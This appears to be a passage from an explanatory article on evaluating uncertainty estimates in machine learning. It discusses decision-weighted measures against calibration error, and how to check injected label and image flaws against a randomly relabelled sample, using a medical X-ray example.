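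The last tool helps to choose what to measure. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a measure ranks models by how useful they are for decisions. For example, if missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat everyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. Here are two models for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

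| Model | Predictions | ECE | False alarms | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for everyone | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| B | 5% for 600 patients, 6 of them ill; 60% for 400, 194 of them ill | 0.07 | 206 | 6 | 260 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its decisions lead to three times the loss. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is equivalent to averaging the loss from decisions over all thresholds, weighted equally. Schneider and colleagues argue that equal weights rarely match real decisions, and propose weighting thresholds by how plausible they are for the task.

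The evidence for decision-specific measures is encouraging but limited. A case study on selling wind power compared each measure's ranking of the models with their ranking by profit. The median rank correlation was 0.16 for two of the new measures and −0.24 for the expected calibration error (ECE). Even the higher correlation is weak, and the middle 90% of results for one of the new measures ranged from −0.16 to 0.38. Each new measure also fits only one type of decision, and its chosen weights may be wrong. In a factorial test, such a measure can show which combinations of conditions lead to worse decisions, but a team still needs accuracy and the signed gap to see why.

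### Injected and natural imperfections

The main objection to factorial tests is that injected imperfections differ from natural ones. An experimenter flips labels at random, regardless of which images are blurred, but in a real hospital blurry images have more wrong labels. Franzen and colleagues expect the same in tissue images, since annotators are more likely to miss a faintly stained cell. This difference can matter, since the earlier ranking of out-of-distribution detectors depended on whether the label errors were human or random.

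Making injected flaws more realistic helps only if someone knows what the natural flaws look like. It is better to also test the model on a small, carefully relabelled sample from the place of use. In the X-ray example, several radiologists could grade 400 images from the second hospital, which would measure the gap there to within about 5 points.

Suppose the model's training data have both flaws and the gap in the sample is +11 points. That agrees with the +12 in the factorial test and rules out the +3 predicted by adding the separate effects. If the gap were +25, the injected flaws would be missing something important about the real ones. The gaps could match by coincidence, so the team should also compare mean confidence, accuracy and coverage.

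The images must be a random sample. If the radiologists recheck only cases where the model disagrees with the recorded label, they can correct label errors that lower the model's measured accuracy but not those that raise it, so the measured accuracy will be too high. A random sample also shows how many of the original labels are wrong and whether the errors are concentrated on blurry images. The team can use this information to improve the injected noise or to correct larger tests with noisy labels. If the team no longer needs the sample as a test set, they can also use it to recalibrate the prediction sets, as in audited conformal prediction.

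On its own, the relabelled sample shows how wrong the uncertainty estimates are at that hospital now, but not which flaw is responsible or what will happen if the patients change again. The factorial test shows how the injected flaws affect the tested models, separately and together. It can disprove the assumption that effects always add, but it can't show how large the interaction is in a real hospital.

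With a larger budget, a team could build a small factorial test from natural flaws. Experts would correct the training labels, and the team would train one model on the original labels and one on the corrected ones, then test both on 400 relabelled images from each hospital. If the two models' results on the same image had a correlation of 0.75, the interaction contrast would have an interval of about ±5 points. That is precise enough to detect the 14-point interaction in the earlier blurry X-ray example, but not a 3-point one.
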